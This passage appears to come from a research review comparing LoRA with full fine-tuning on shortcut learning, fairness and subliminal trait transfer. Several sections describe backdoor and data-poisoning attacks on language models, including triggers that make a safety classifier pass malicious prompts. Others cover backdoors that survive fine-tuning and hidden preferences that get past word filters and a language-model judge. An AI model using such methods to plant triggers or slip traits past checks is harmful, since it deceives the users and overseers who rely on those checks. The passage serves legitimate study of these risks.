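The collapse did not happen when Mateos Salles fine-tuned all of CLIP with its usual objective of matching images with captions. The gap was mostly below a tenth of a point, even when every image in the chosen class carried a patch. A checkerboard pattern gave the same result.

This is good evidence that training with captions kept the model accurate on clean images, but weaker evidence that the model ignored the patch, because a model that already classifies nearly all clean images correctly has almost no errors for a patch to correct. Mateos Salles did not report what happened when the patch of one class appeared on an image of another. The result for the largest patch is also hard to interpret, because that patch was the size of the whole image. If it hid the picture, the model could only have kept its accuracy by using the patch. Mateos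 Salles notes that these tests covered one version of CLIP and one dataset.

### Triggers and wrong labels

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a shortcut by giving some training examples a trigger and a chosen label. The model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker uses no trigger and only mislabels some examples to lower the model's accuracy.

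Whether a cue's label agrees with the text matters for rank. The dated reviews had correct labels, so a model could use the date, the review or both and give the same answer. A backdoor trigger usually comes with a label that contradicts the text, so the model has to answer the same text differently with and without the trigger.

Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, argue that LoRA makes this separation harder. Their theory starts from how a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. Let h(x) be the list of n numbers that a layer receives for an input x. In full fine-tuning, a step on x′ changes the layer's output on x in proportion to

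h(x)ᵀ h(x′)

which is large when the two lists are similar. In LoRA's first step only B changes, and B receives Ah(x) instead of h(x). The change is therefore proportional to

h(x)ᵀ AᵀA h(x′)

The two methods differ only by the matrix AᵀA. Since A has r rows, AᵀA keeps at most r of the n input directions and removes the rest. With LoRA's usual random start, it scales each direction it keeps by about one third. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, a rank-8 adapter therefore starts with only 8 of the 1,024 directions. A higher learning rate can make up for the scaling, but not for the missing directions.

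Liang and colleagues show that, by measures from information theory, LoRA's training is simpler than full fine-tuning whenever the rank is below n and the starting values of the matrix A are small. They conclude that LoRA should be more resistant to backdoors but suffer more from untargeted poisoning. A backdoor succeeds only if the clean and triggered examples push the weights in nearly independent directions, so that the model can learn both behaviours, and LoRA has fewer directions available to keep them apart. Untargeted poisoning does the most damage when the mislabelled examples push the weights along the same directions as the clean ones, and this overlap is more likely when there are fewer directions.

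If the lists for two unrelated inputs are at right angles, their cosine similarity is 0. After a random projection to r numbers, the similarity is typically about 1/√r in size and can be positive or negative. That is 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.04 at rank 512, so at a low rank, a step on one example also disturbs unrelated ones.

The theory is limited because it describes the beginning of training in a very wide network, where A hardly changes. In practice LoRA trains A too, and A can learn to detect the trigger. Liang and colleagues found a sign of this in their own experiments. In their theory, the size of A's starting values should affect both kinds of attack, but it made little difference to untargeted poisoning. They suggest this is because the weights move away from where they started.

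### Experiments on poisoned data

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on six binary classification tasks. They used rank 8 by default, trained for at most 10,000 steps and repeated every run five times. As the theory predicted, full fine-tuning was more robust to randomly flipped labels than low-rank fine-tuning. The difference was small on SST-2 (sentiment) but clear on QNLI (question answering) and QQP (matching similar questions), and it widened as more labels were flipped.

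The order reversed with backdoors. On test examples with the trigger, LoRA's results were up to 30% better than those of full fine-tuning on SST-2 and QQP, and about equal on CoLA, a test of grammar. Neither method lost accuracy on ordinary examples, so checking the model on clean data would not have revealed the backdoor.

LoRA was also more accurate than full fine-tuning against four other backdoor attacks. Its accuracy was 85.5% against one of them, compared with 75.3% for full fine-tuning, and 89.1% against another, compared with 82.9%. The difference was less than two points for the other two. One of those two attacks reduced both methods' accuracy to just over 50%, so LoRA's advantage there had no practical value.

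A test on the generative model Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results. With 2% of the training data poisoned, three backdoors succeeded in 90.9%, 92.9% and 86.9% of cases after full fine-tuning, and in 84.8%, 88.9% and 84.8% after LoRA. The success rate was lower with LoRA each time, but most of the attacks still worked. The percentages are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the test had 99 prompts. If so, the differences are six, four and two prompts.

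### Random label errors and the opposite theory

Liang and colleagues compared ranks from 4 to 512. All of them did well after training on clean data, but randomly flipping labels markedly reduced accuracy at ranks below a certain threshold, which was 16 on SST-2.

Steele's theory of label noise predicts the reverse. It treats a low rank as protection, because a small adapter cannot memorise every wrong label, and it gives the best rank as proportional to

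(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2s+1))

where n is now the number of examples, d the width of the layer, η the share of wrong labels and s a measure of how quickly a higher rank improves the fit to the true pattern. The best rank falls as the noise rises. It falls slowly, though. With s = 1, which Steele considers typical along with values up to 2, going from no wrong labels to 40% lowers the best rank by only about a tenth. Even if the theory is right, noise alone is a weak reason to choose a much lower rank.

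The two accounts may describe different stages of training. Steele also argues that LoRA learns the clean pattern early and memorises wrong labels later, and that a lower rank prolongs the early stage. Liang and colleagues used batches of 8, so 10,000 steps cover 80,000 examples. QQP has about 363,000 training pairs, so a model saw less than a quarter of them, once each. It had little opportunity to memorise anything, so the protection Steele describes would not yet have mattered, but clean and mislabelled examples would have interfered with each other from the first step. This explanation would reconcile the results, but neither group tested it.

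The high-rank adapters may also have seemed robust to wrong labels because they were trained at a lower learning rate, where a mislabelled example moves the weights less. Liang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low ranks and a tenth of that for high ranks and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so these rates seem reasonable for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, but not for comparing one LoRA rank with another.

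### Backdoors at different ranks

In the same sweep, resistance to backdoors fell as the rank rose. The learning rate is a less likely explanation here, because the high-rank adapters learned the rare trigger better despite their lower learning rates, which should have made it harder to learn. Liang and colleagues advise users who worry about backdoors to choose the lowest rank that still performs well on the task.

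An independent sweep supports these findings. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 language model to recognise malicious prompts, using 546 ordinary examples and 25 poisoned ones. The backdoor trigger made the classifier pass malicious prompts as harmless in 52.8% of cases on average at rank 8, and in 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%, so the rank-8 adapters had learned the task about as well as the others.

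The protection at rank 8 was limited. With fewer poisoned examples, the attack also succeeded only some of the time at rank 16, 45.6% with 18 examples and 56.1% with 19. Halving the rank therefore had about the same effect as removing six or seven of the 25 poisoned examples. Model size and the choice of trigger also affected success. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the smaller version of the model but produced 58% success on the 7-billion-weight version. Using a different trigger lowered average success at rank 16 from 100% to 79.4%.

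Lelle's standard recipe used 200 training steps, so a longer run might have brought rank 8 closer to the others. Still, two research groups using different models and tasks found effects in the same direction, and both groups' low-rank adapters performed normally on clean data. The backdoor result is therefore more convincing than the trend for heavy dates, where the low-rank adapters had often not learned the task.

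The two results point in opposite directions but are compatible. Dates planted in large numbers are a strong signal that agrees with the labels, and an adapter can learn it before anything else. A backdoor in 25 of 571 examples is a weak signal that works against the task. In both cases the low-rank adapter learned the stronger signal and neglected the weaker one. The single country names fit this pattern, since they were a weak cue and had less influence at low rank.

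Lelle also traced where the backdoor acted by replacing internal signals in a poisoned model and measuring whether the trigger still worked. Replacing the output of certain middle and later MLP layers reduced the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%. Replacing one of the signals in the attention layers made no meaningful difference. The choice of layers to adapt might therefore affect how easily a model picks up a trigger, but Lelle adapted both kinds in every run and did not compare them directly.

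### Backdoors that are already in the model

A low-rank update that changes the model little resists new triggers, but it will also remove little of a backdoor that is already there. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) finds that backdoors in pretrained models survive ordinary low-rank fine-tuning on clean data. With DoRA, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum.

The paper attributes this to the task as much as to the rank. The poisoned models were already quite accurate on the new task before fine-tuning, so training on clean examples did little to change them. The paper proposes RoRA, a regularised form of LoRA, which reduced attack success rates to single digits or low double digits. With RoBERTa on SST-2, RoRA kept clean accuracy high and attack success low over a wide range of ranks.

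## Do minority groups fare worse under LoRA?

In most real data, the cue occurs naturally and usually, but not always, accompanies the label. The examples that break this pattern form a minority group, and a model that relies on the cue gets many of them wrong. But a model may also do badly on a minority group because the training data contained too few examples of that group, or because the model has not learned the task well. So results on natural data are harder to interpret than results on planted dates.

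The usual image benchmarks are Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and CelebA, where it is the person's gender. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) reports that more than 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training set are women. Blond men make up about 1% of the images.

For language models, researchers often use HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. In ordinary training data, the answer is usually yes when the sentences share most of their words. In the part of HANS that tests this cue, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, as in "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The answer is yes for only half of these pairs, so a model that relies entirely on shared words scores 50%.

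### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared how models perform across demographic groups after LoRA and after full fine-tuning. They trained two image models, ViT-Base and the larger Swin-v2-Large, to judge gender or age from photographs of faces, and grouped the results by race. They also trained two language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, to detect hate speech, and grouped the texts by the people they targeted, such as Buddhists or Christians. LoRA matched full fine-tuning's overall performance on every task, though some tasks needed a higher rank.

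Across five seeds, LoRA did not consistently make results worse for any group. The accuracy of the worst group and the gap between the best and worst groups were about the same under LoRA and full fine-tuning. On ViT-Base, however, LoRA was less accurate at judging the age of Black people and had a larger equalised odds difference for Asian people when judging gender (the larger of the differences between two groups' true positive rates and between their false positive rates). Both disadvantages disappeared with Swin-v2-Large. Changing LoRA's rank made little difference, even up to the full width of the models' layers, which is 768 on ViT-Base and 4,096 on the language models.

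One experiment by Ding and colleagues comes close to testing shortcut learning. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating into English has to choose between them. They trained two language models on translations that always used the stereotypical pronoun for a person's occupation. Both models learned the stereotype under both methods. Mistral 7B was about equally biased with either method, while Llama-2 7B was less biased with LoRA. Once the rank was high enough for good translations, raising it further hardly changed the bias.

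Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion the same month in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*. They trained language models to classify IMDb film reviews and short SST2 sentences as positive or negative. In each dataset, they made one class the minority by removing some of its training examples. The table shows the accuracy gap between the two classes in percentage points.

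| | GPT-2, IMDb | GPT-2, SST2 | OPT 1.3B, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Das and colleagues label this setting 25/75. GPT-2 had larger gaps in their 50/50 setting, so they probably kept 75% of the minority examples in the first setting and 50% in the second. The trend was also less regular in the 50/50 setting. On IMDb, GPT-2 had a smaller gap at rank 64 (10.3 points) than under full fine-tuning (11.2), and on SST2 its gap was larger at rank 8 than at rank 2.

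The trend is clear for GPT-2 and almost absent for OPT 1.3B, a larger model. OPT's IMDb figures are identical in both settings, which suggests a copying error, so they are not useful evidence. Das and colleagues ran most experiments only once, and a half-point difference between single runs means very little.

They also tried to make Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B less toxic. They collected the models' toxic completions of prompts about gender and sexual orientation, had another language model write five harmless alternatives to each, and fine-tuned the models on those alternatives. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic completions, but LoRA at low ranks left most of them. The lower the rank, the closer the model's word probabilities stayed to those of the original.

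### Why the two studies differ

In their classification tests, Das and colleagues define the minority by its label rather than by whether its examples break a pattern. In IMDb, the minority is the positive reviews. No cue suggests the wrong label for these reviews, so the gap between the classes doesn't measure shortcut learning.

A classifier that has learned the task poorly will show such a gap even when the data contain no cue. Suppose it gives each text a score, the scores within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one class is twice as common as the other. If the two class averages are 2 apart, the cut-off that makes the fewest errors gets 91% of the common class right but only 74% of the rare one, because the common label is more likely to be right in doubtful cases. If the averages are 4 apart, the figures are 98.5% and 96.6%. The gap shrinks from 17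 points to 2 only because the classifier separates the classes better. Das and colleagues found that GPT-2 separated the two classes more widely at higher ranks.

Their low-rank adapters may have been undertrained. For classification they report a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and no separate rate for LoRA, although Thinking Machines found that LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. On OPT, LoRA's accuracy on the minority class was always within 1.9 points of full fine-tuning's, and the learning rate alone can produce differences of that size. Tuning the learning rate was enough to close a gap of about that size in Alderete and colleagues' study of unsafe prompts.

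Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of similar overall accuracy. Their groups also contain both labels, so a tendency to guess the common label does not automatically disadvantage one group. They also tried much higher ranks than Das and colleagues, whose ranks of 2 to 64 cover the range where an adapter is most likely to fall short on a difficult task.

In both studies, LoRA's disadvantage depended on the base model. It faded from ViT-Base to Swin-v2-Large in one and from GPT-2 to OPT 1.3B in the other. This would be expected if the disadvantage comes from difficulty learning the task, because a stronger pretrained model needs to change less to learn it.

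Ding and colleagues found no strong relationship between a demographic group's size and its accuracy. A possible reason, suggested by *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), is that a group's share of the training data matters more when the pretrained model already represents that group differently from others. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning of CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, balancing groups defined by image type raised their accuracy by about 3 points. Balancing demographic groups, which the model separated less clearly, had less effect.

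The toxicity result also seems to be a case of learning too little. A low-rank adapter that leaves the original behaviour in place has not learned a new shortcut. Das and colleagues trained for one epoch with 256 examples per step, so the adapters may have needed more steps or a higher learning rate. The result is still a useful warning against assuming that fine-tuning with a small adapter has removed an unwanted behaviour.

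The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ding and colleagues tested LoRA after it had learned the task and found that it did little harm to any group. Das and colleagues' results are closer to what a user gets from a small model, a very low rank and an untuned learning rate. Those results are a problem for that user, but the evidence doesn't show that shortcuts cause them.

### Equal accuracy, mixed results

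*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025) later compared rank-8 LoRA with full fine-tuning on several models. Its most informative test used DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset. Toxic comments there mention groups such as women or Muslims more often than other comments do, so a model can use these mentions as a cue for toxicity. The table gives overall accuracy and the largest equalised odds difference between groups, with 95% confidence intervals.

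| DistilBERT on Civil Comments | LoRA, rank 8 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 94.5% | about 94.7% |
| Largest difference by gender | 50–51 points | 62–64 points |
| Largest difference by race | 46–49 points | 26–35 points |

LoRA did better on gender and worse on race at nearly the same accuracy. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that there is no consistent pattern, and shows that similar accuracy does not guarantee equal treatment of groups. A model that treated any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity would wrongly flag more harmless comments about them. The equalised odds difference is not enough to establish that this happened, because it may come from missed toxic comments instead.

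When LoRA fails to learn the task, it can look either less fair or fairer than full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA's accuracy was about 78%, compared with 88.5% for full fine-tuning, and its largest difference by gender was 23 to 36 points, compared with 6 to 8. LoRA looked fairer when ViT-Base was used to classify whether a person was over 30. The largest difference between races in how often it answered "over 30" was 23 to 28 points, compared with 34 to 39 under full fine-tuning, but its accuracy was only about 65%, compared with 85%. Fairness of this kind has little value, because a classifier that barely tells old from young has little opportunity to treat races differently.

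Whether a disparity grows can also depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), LoRA lowered a speech recogniser's overall word error rate from 21.6% to 17.7%. However, the error rate for Black speakers rose from 1.99 to 2.20 times that for Asian speakers, because the groups with the lowest error rates gained more. A ratio can rise even as the absolute gap narrows. If two groups' error rates fell from 20% and 10% to 17.6% and 8%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.2, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to 9.6. The study compared LoRA with the model before fine-tuning, so it does not show how full fine-tuning would have done.

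### Earlier results on HANS

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fine-tuned models rely on shared words. The study fine-tuned OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion weights on 2 to 128 examples from either MNLI or a smaller dataset called RTE, then tested them on the part of HANS described above.

The smallest models did poorly on HANS, even with more training data. Larger ones improved, and in many runs they did at least as well on HANS as on ordinary test examples. Results varied widely with the choice of training examples, even for the same model.

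Mosbach and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on 16 RTE examples and found that they performed very similarly to full fine-tuning on both RTE and HANS. This is weak evidence that the two methods rely equally on shared words, because a model has little opportunity to learn from 16 examples that shared words are a dependable cue. They also chose the checkpoint that did best on HANS in each run, which would hide a case where one method did well on HANS briefly and then came to rely on the cue.

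The choice of checkpoint greatly affected the results of their full fine-tuning runs. When they selected checkpoints by accuracy on ordinary examples, as a user normally would, only the largest models did well on HANS. Selecting by HANS accuracy made smaller models look good too. They found that 50 HANS examples were enough to pick out the good checkpoints of a 13-billion-weight model, so a user who already suspects a cue can check for it with only a few examples.

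*Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) compared rank-8 LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, using both ordinary test examples and versions altered to mislead a model. LoRA was slightly more accurate on the ordinary examples (90.0% vs. 88.7%) but less accurate on the altered ones (30.9% vs. 36.6%). About half of that gap comes from RTE, where LoRA scored 22.2% and full fine-tuning 41.8%. LoRA was ahead by 4.6 points on sentiment. Altered inputs can exploit many weaknesses besides a learned cue, so these scores don't measure shortcut reliance directly.

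### Prompt tuning on Waterbirds and CelebA

Few published studies compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on Waterbirds or CelebA using the same pretrained model, though worst-group figures exist for a variant called FVAE-LoRA. There are more results for prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Phan and colleagues give worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, in which every example counts equally, and for a method of their own that balances the progress of all the groups:

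| | Full fine-tuning, ResNet-50 | Prompt tuning, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 23 million | 94,000 |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| Waterbirds, balanced training | 91.9% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| CelebA, balanced training | 91.4% | 92.0% |

The two columns use different pretrained models, so comparing them can't show whether prompt tuning itself helps or harms. Training only 94,000 parameters did not prevent the model from learning the shortcut. On Waterbirds, ordinary prompt tuning reached 97.5% average accuracy but misclassified more than a third of the worst group. Changing the training objective raised worst-group accuracy by at least 20 points in every case, far more than the difference between the columns. However, balanced training requires a group label for every training example.

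Their CLIP results compare training methods on a single pretrained model. On Waterbirds with the large ViT-L/14 version, ordinary training of about 786,000 parameters gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.1%. Training an adapter layer with 524,000 parameters gave 76.1%, and prompt tuning with 12,288 gave 84.3%. Average accuracy was between 96.8% and 97.8% for all three, so the models with smaller updates had not simply learned less.

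This is some of the better evidence for the protective view, but it has limits. Phan and colleagues ran only the prompt tuning themselves and took the other figures from earlier studies, so the methods may not have been tuned in the same way. None of the three methods is LoRA or full fine-tuning. CLIP's worst-group accuracy before any fine-tuning was 34.0%, the lowest of all, so leaving a pretrained model mostly unchanged can't be what protects the minority group here.

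Training fewer parameters did not always help. In *FairFedMed* (2025), which covers medical images held at separate sites, LoRA beat prompt tuning by 3% on a standard accuracy measure and by 6% on a version that penalises differences between groups. The training objective also had a large effect. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that its method for protecting minority groups raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 55.0% with prompt tuning and 30.9% with adapter layers.

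### Telling cue reliance from poor learning

Several checks can help show whether a model scores low on its worst group because it relies on the cue or because it fails to learn about rare examples.

The simplest way to test for a shortcut is to compare groups that share a label. Suppose two classifiers both recognise 60% of water birds on land. If one recognises 95% of water birds on water, the background evidently affects its predictions. If the other recognises only 63%, it has trouble with water birds in general, perhaps because they are the rarer class. Das and colleagues' experiment doesn't allow this comparison, because each of their groups contains every example with a given label.

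Even a large difference between groups with the same label is not conclusive, since the birds photographed in the two groups may differ in species or in how hard they are to recognise. Pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds controls for this. If the prediction changes with the background, the model is using the cue. If it is wrong on both, the model has not learned to recognise the bird. The text equivalent is to swap only the group mentioned in a comment.

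Accuracy on the rare training examples helps explain the remaining errors. If a model gets these examples right but fails on new ones, it has probably memorised them. One that gets them wrong even in training either followed the cue or lacked the capacity or time to fit them, and the background swap can show which. Ding and colleagues have indirect evidence on memorisation. They tried to guess from a model's outputs which examples it had trained on, and succeeded about equally often with LoRA and full fine-tuning, or slightly less often with LoRA on Swin-v2-Large. So at similar training loss, LoRA had not memorised much less than full fine-tuning.

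Changing the number of rare examples can also change how reliable the shortcut is, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scarcity. LaBonte and colleagues removed land birds at random from Waterbirds until both classes were the same size, and worst-group accuracy fell. They attribute this to the loss of land birds on water, a group that was already small. But removing those birds also made a water background a more reliable sign of a water bird. Shrinking all four groups by the same factor would test scarcity alone.

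Another test is to retrain only the model's last layer on data in which all groups are equally common. Phan and colleagues list results for this method on a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50, where worst-group accuracy rose from 70.0% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 45.0% to 88.3% on CelebA. The network must already have contained good features for birds and hair, but its last layer had given too much weight to the cue. If the same retraining brought a LoRA model up to the level of a fully fine-tuned one, poor features could not explain its low score before retraining. Researchers should also try the method on the pretrained model without fine-tuning, since the useful features may have been there from the start.

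## Does low rank help hidden traits spread from training data?

Language models can pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data, unlike a planted date or a watery background, which is visible once someone looks for it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a model called the teacher receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers. They fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. The student then answers "cat" far more often than before training when asked for its favourite animal.

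The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on number lists generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The share of answers naming a cat rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. When they trained smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models on the same lists, no model's share rose by as much as one percentage point.

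### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal signals. They found that the instruction about cats affects the teacher much as such a vector would. The vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which digits it picks. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the digits. A student with the same starting weights can predict those digits better by learning the same vector, which also makes it favour cats. Another model represents cats differently, so training on the digits doesn't make it favour cats.

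They tested this by removing the vector from the teacher's signals while it wrote the lists. Students trained on those lists showed almost no preference for cats. When they added the vector and left out the instruction, the preference transferred. In a trained student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect, so one direction explains much of it but not all.

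Each list pushes the student only weakly along this direction, but the push is consistent, so it can add up over many examples, as the gradients from planted dates do. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) models the student's task as recovering a steering vector from noisy data, which helps explain why demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples.

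### Is this a shortcut?

Subliminal learning resembles shortcut learning in that a simple, broad change to the model helps it fit narrow training data. The student could fit the number lists by learning only which digits tend to follow which, or by shifting all its outputs slightly towards cats. The two solutions differ only on questions that are not in the training data.

Researchers measure how often the student expresses the teacher's preference. They cannot measure a cue gap, because there is no visible cue to remove from a test example. There is also no label that a cue stops predicting. The student continues number lists as well as ever, and the unwanted behaviour appears on a different task.

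The trait is also less coincidental than a planted date, because the teacher wrote the lists under an instruction to love cats. A student that shifts towards cats has therefore recovered part of what produced its data, though it may have recovered only the topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also trained students on lists from a teacher instructed to hate cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

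### The claim that LoRA causes the effect

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues compared ranks using 10,000 number lists per dataset. Traits transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, weakly at very low and high ranks, and not at all under full fine-tuning. The best rank was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for a preference for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all.

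The paper's own results show that the prompt mattered at least as much as the rank. The table gives the share of answers containing "wolf" after training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the share was 8.9%.

| System prompt | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..." | 1.2% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
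| "You are Claude, created by Anthropic..." | 38.9% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 56.5% | 14.4% |
| "You are helpful." | 11.6% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 11.4% | 10.1% |

Rank 1 already transferred the preference strongly with the second prompt, but no rank transferred much with the third. Students trained with the Qwen prompt also lost most of the effect when Nief and colleagues tested them without it. When they switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in cat and eagle students, the preference largely vanished. Switching it on only at that word restored most of the preference, so the model's name acted much like an unintended backdoor trigger.

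Blank and colleagues also reported that full fine-tuning failed to transfer preferences in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They reported that transfer also required an optimiser like Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent failed to transfer preferences even when it reached a similar training loss.

Another of their experiments already suggested that LoRA was not essential. They steered each teacher with a vector for a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and had it generate 100,000 lists. Students trained on these lists with full fine-tuning still learned the vector and showed the trait, though less strongly than with LoRA. The similarity between the learned direction and the teacher's was above 0.3 for every trait, compared with above 0.5 for LoRA.

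### A learning rate for each rank

Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues reproduced their inverted U, then searched for the best rate at each rank. With these tuned rates, the left side of the curve disappeared, and the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks, where it had barely transferred at the shared rate. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named a cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Transfer also fell as rank increased for owls, dogs and dolphins.

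Tuning also widened the range of traits that transfer. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, steering Qwen towards frogs or rabbits had no effect, and neither preference passed to a student. Feng and colleagues transferred both strongly at rank 1, but only within a narrow range of learning rates. They also used a different measure, mentions of the animal in everyday answers. So a trait that fails to transfer in one set-up may transfer in another.

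At each rank, the researchers picked the learning rate at which the student expressed the trait most strongly, excluding rates that made its answers incoherent. A user who didn't know about the trait would more likely pick the rate with the lowest held-out loss.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with that rule. For cats and dolphins, transfer still fell as rank rose. For owls and dogs, the learning rates with the lowest held-out loss were too low for the trait to transfer, so the trait stayed weak at every rank. A user with a rank-1 adapter could therefore get a strong hidden preference in some cases and almost none in others, though this check used only one seed per animal.

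The choice of learning rate doesn't explain the whole decline, however. Low ranks transferred the traits over a range of learning rates, while rank 256 and full fine-tuning transferred little at any learning rate tested. This is better evidence for an effect of rank than a comparison of the best scores alone.

### Penalties and more data

If a low rank strengthens transfer because it restricts the update, other restrictions should do the same. Feng and colleagues tested this with two standard penalties on the entries of A and B. After each training step with learning rate η, an L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies every entry by

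1 − ηλ

which shrinks large entries by more than small ones. An L1 penalty moves every entry towards zero by the fixed amount ηλ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Neither penalty lowers the formal rank limit.

The students were trained on 10,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher. In single runs without a penalty, a rank-8 student named a cat in 62% of answers and a rank-128 student in none. The rank-128 student reached 80% with an L1 penalty and 78% with an L2 penalty, so with either one it acquired the trait at least as strongly as the rank-8 student. At rank 256, the penalties gave 71% and 79%. These figures come from whichever of three strengths of each penalty produced the most transfer, so an arbitrary strength may produce less.

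Larger datasets had a similar effect. At 10,000 lists, adapters of rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference. At 500,000, adapters of every tested rank acquired it strongly, with little difference between ranks. Full fine-tuning also produced a strong preference at that size, though the amount of data it needed varied with the animal, and dogs required a million lists. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for subliminal learning, but a low rank greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

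A larger dataset usually means more training steps, so they also trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists. The students memorised the lists within a few passes. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at high ranks it stayed below the level reached after two passes over 25,800 lists. The repeated runs processed almost eight times as many examples, so extra steps alone can't explain the benefit of more data.

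Feng and colleagues regard more data as another form of regularisation. A student that memorises has to store something new for every list, whereas a shift towards cats takes the same capacity for 10,000 lists as for 500,000. The argument that low rank is protective also contrasts general patterns with memorised examples, but here the general pattern is the hidden trait.

The amount of data also explains part of the disagreement about optimisers. With a rank-8 student and 4,500 training steps, plain gradient descent transferred the preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 repeated ones. Adam transferred it even from the repeated lists.

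### Preferences hidden in ordinary text

In a related setting called phantom transfer, the teacher is instructed to like something, such as Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and it answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing number lists. Word filters and a language-model judge then remove any answers that hint at the preference. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on such data, and the preference transferred more strongly at every LoRA rank than under full fine-tuning. For Catholicism, single runs gave 53% at rank 2, 54% at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% under full fine-tuning. For some other targets, transfer was about equal at all LoRA ranks.

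The result held when they chose the learning rate by held-out loss, so it describes what a user would normally get. But this data contained some visible signs of the trait. About one row in 200 contained words such as "grace" or "reverence", and a stricter judge rejected about half of the rows they sampled from this group. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with that judge, a rank-1 student named Catholicism about half as often. Phantom transfer may therefore be more like learning a faint planted cue than transfer through number lists is.

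The other setting, logit-linear selection, needs no teacher-written text. It starts with an existing collection of answer pairs in which people or models have marked one answer as preferred. A model scores each pair by how much more it favours the preferred answer over the rejected one when instructed to love owls. The student trains only on the high-scoring pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones.

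Where the love of owls transferred, low-rank adapters again acquired it more strongly than fully fine-tuned models did. In DPO, a higher setting of β keeps the student closer to the original model. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the share of stories with owls in them, but raising it to 0.64 reversed some or all of that gain. Evidently, keeping the student too close to the original model can stop it from learning the trait.

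### Traits that need a higher rank

Loving cats may be an unusually simple change for a pretrained model. Feng and colleagues examined a more demanding trait, recognising handwritten digits, in a small image network. The teacher learns to recognise digits through ten outputs and has three spare outputs that are not trained on any labels. A student with the same starting weights is trained only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognise digits.

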